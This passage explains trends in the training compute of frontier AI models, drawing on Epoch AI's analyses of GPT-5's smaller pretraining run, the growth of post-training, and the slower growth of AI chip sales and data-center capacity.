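The largest gaps are among recent models from leading developers, which matter most for a frontier trend. The chart has no Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, and no Claude model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. It also omits GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If the missing models were unusually large, the known record for training compute would be too low. If they were smaller, the chart could overstate typical growth among leading developers.

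GPT-5 may be an example of the second case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used a smaller model and did more post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of data. New methods for teaching models to reason had made this stage much more effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers cut the compute for initial training about tenfold without losing performance.

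The largest models are no longer always the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have reached about 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period. Trends based on the largest models can now differ widely from trends based on the most capable ones. The difference mattered less when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger.

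Epoch AI expected this pause to be temporary because developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up much of the total. Further increases would then require larger training runs overall. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Recent work listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page focuses on chips, data centers and company spending, which are easier to observe from outside than training runs. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

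Both rates are below the fivefold growth estimated for frontier language models. Developers can make up the difference for a while by training for longer, combining several data centers, or giving each training run a larger share of their chips. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power, so their use could still grow faster than the total supply.
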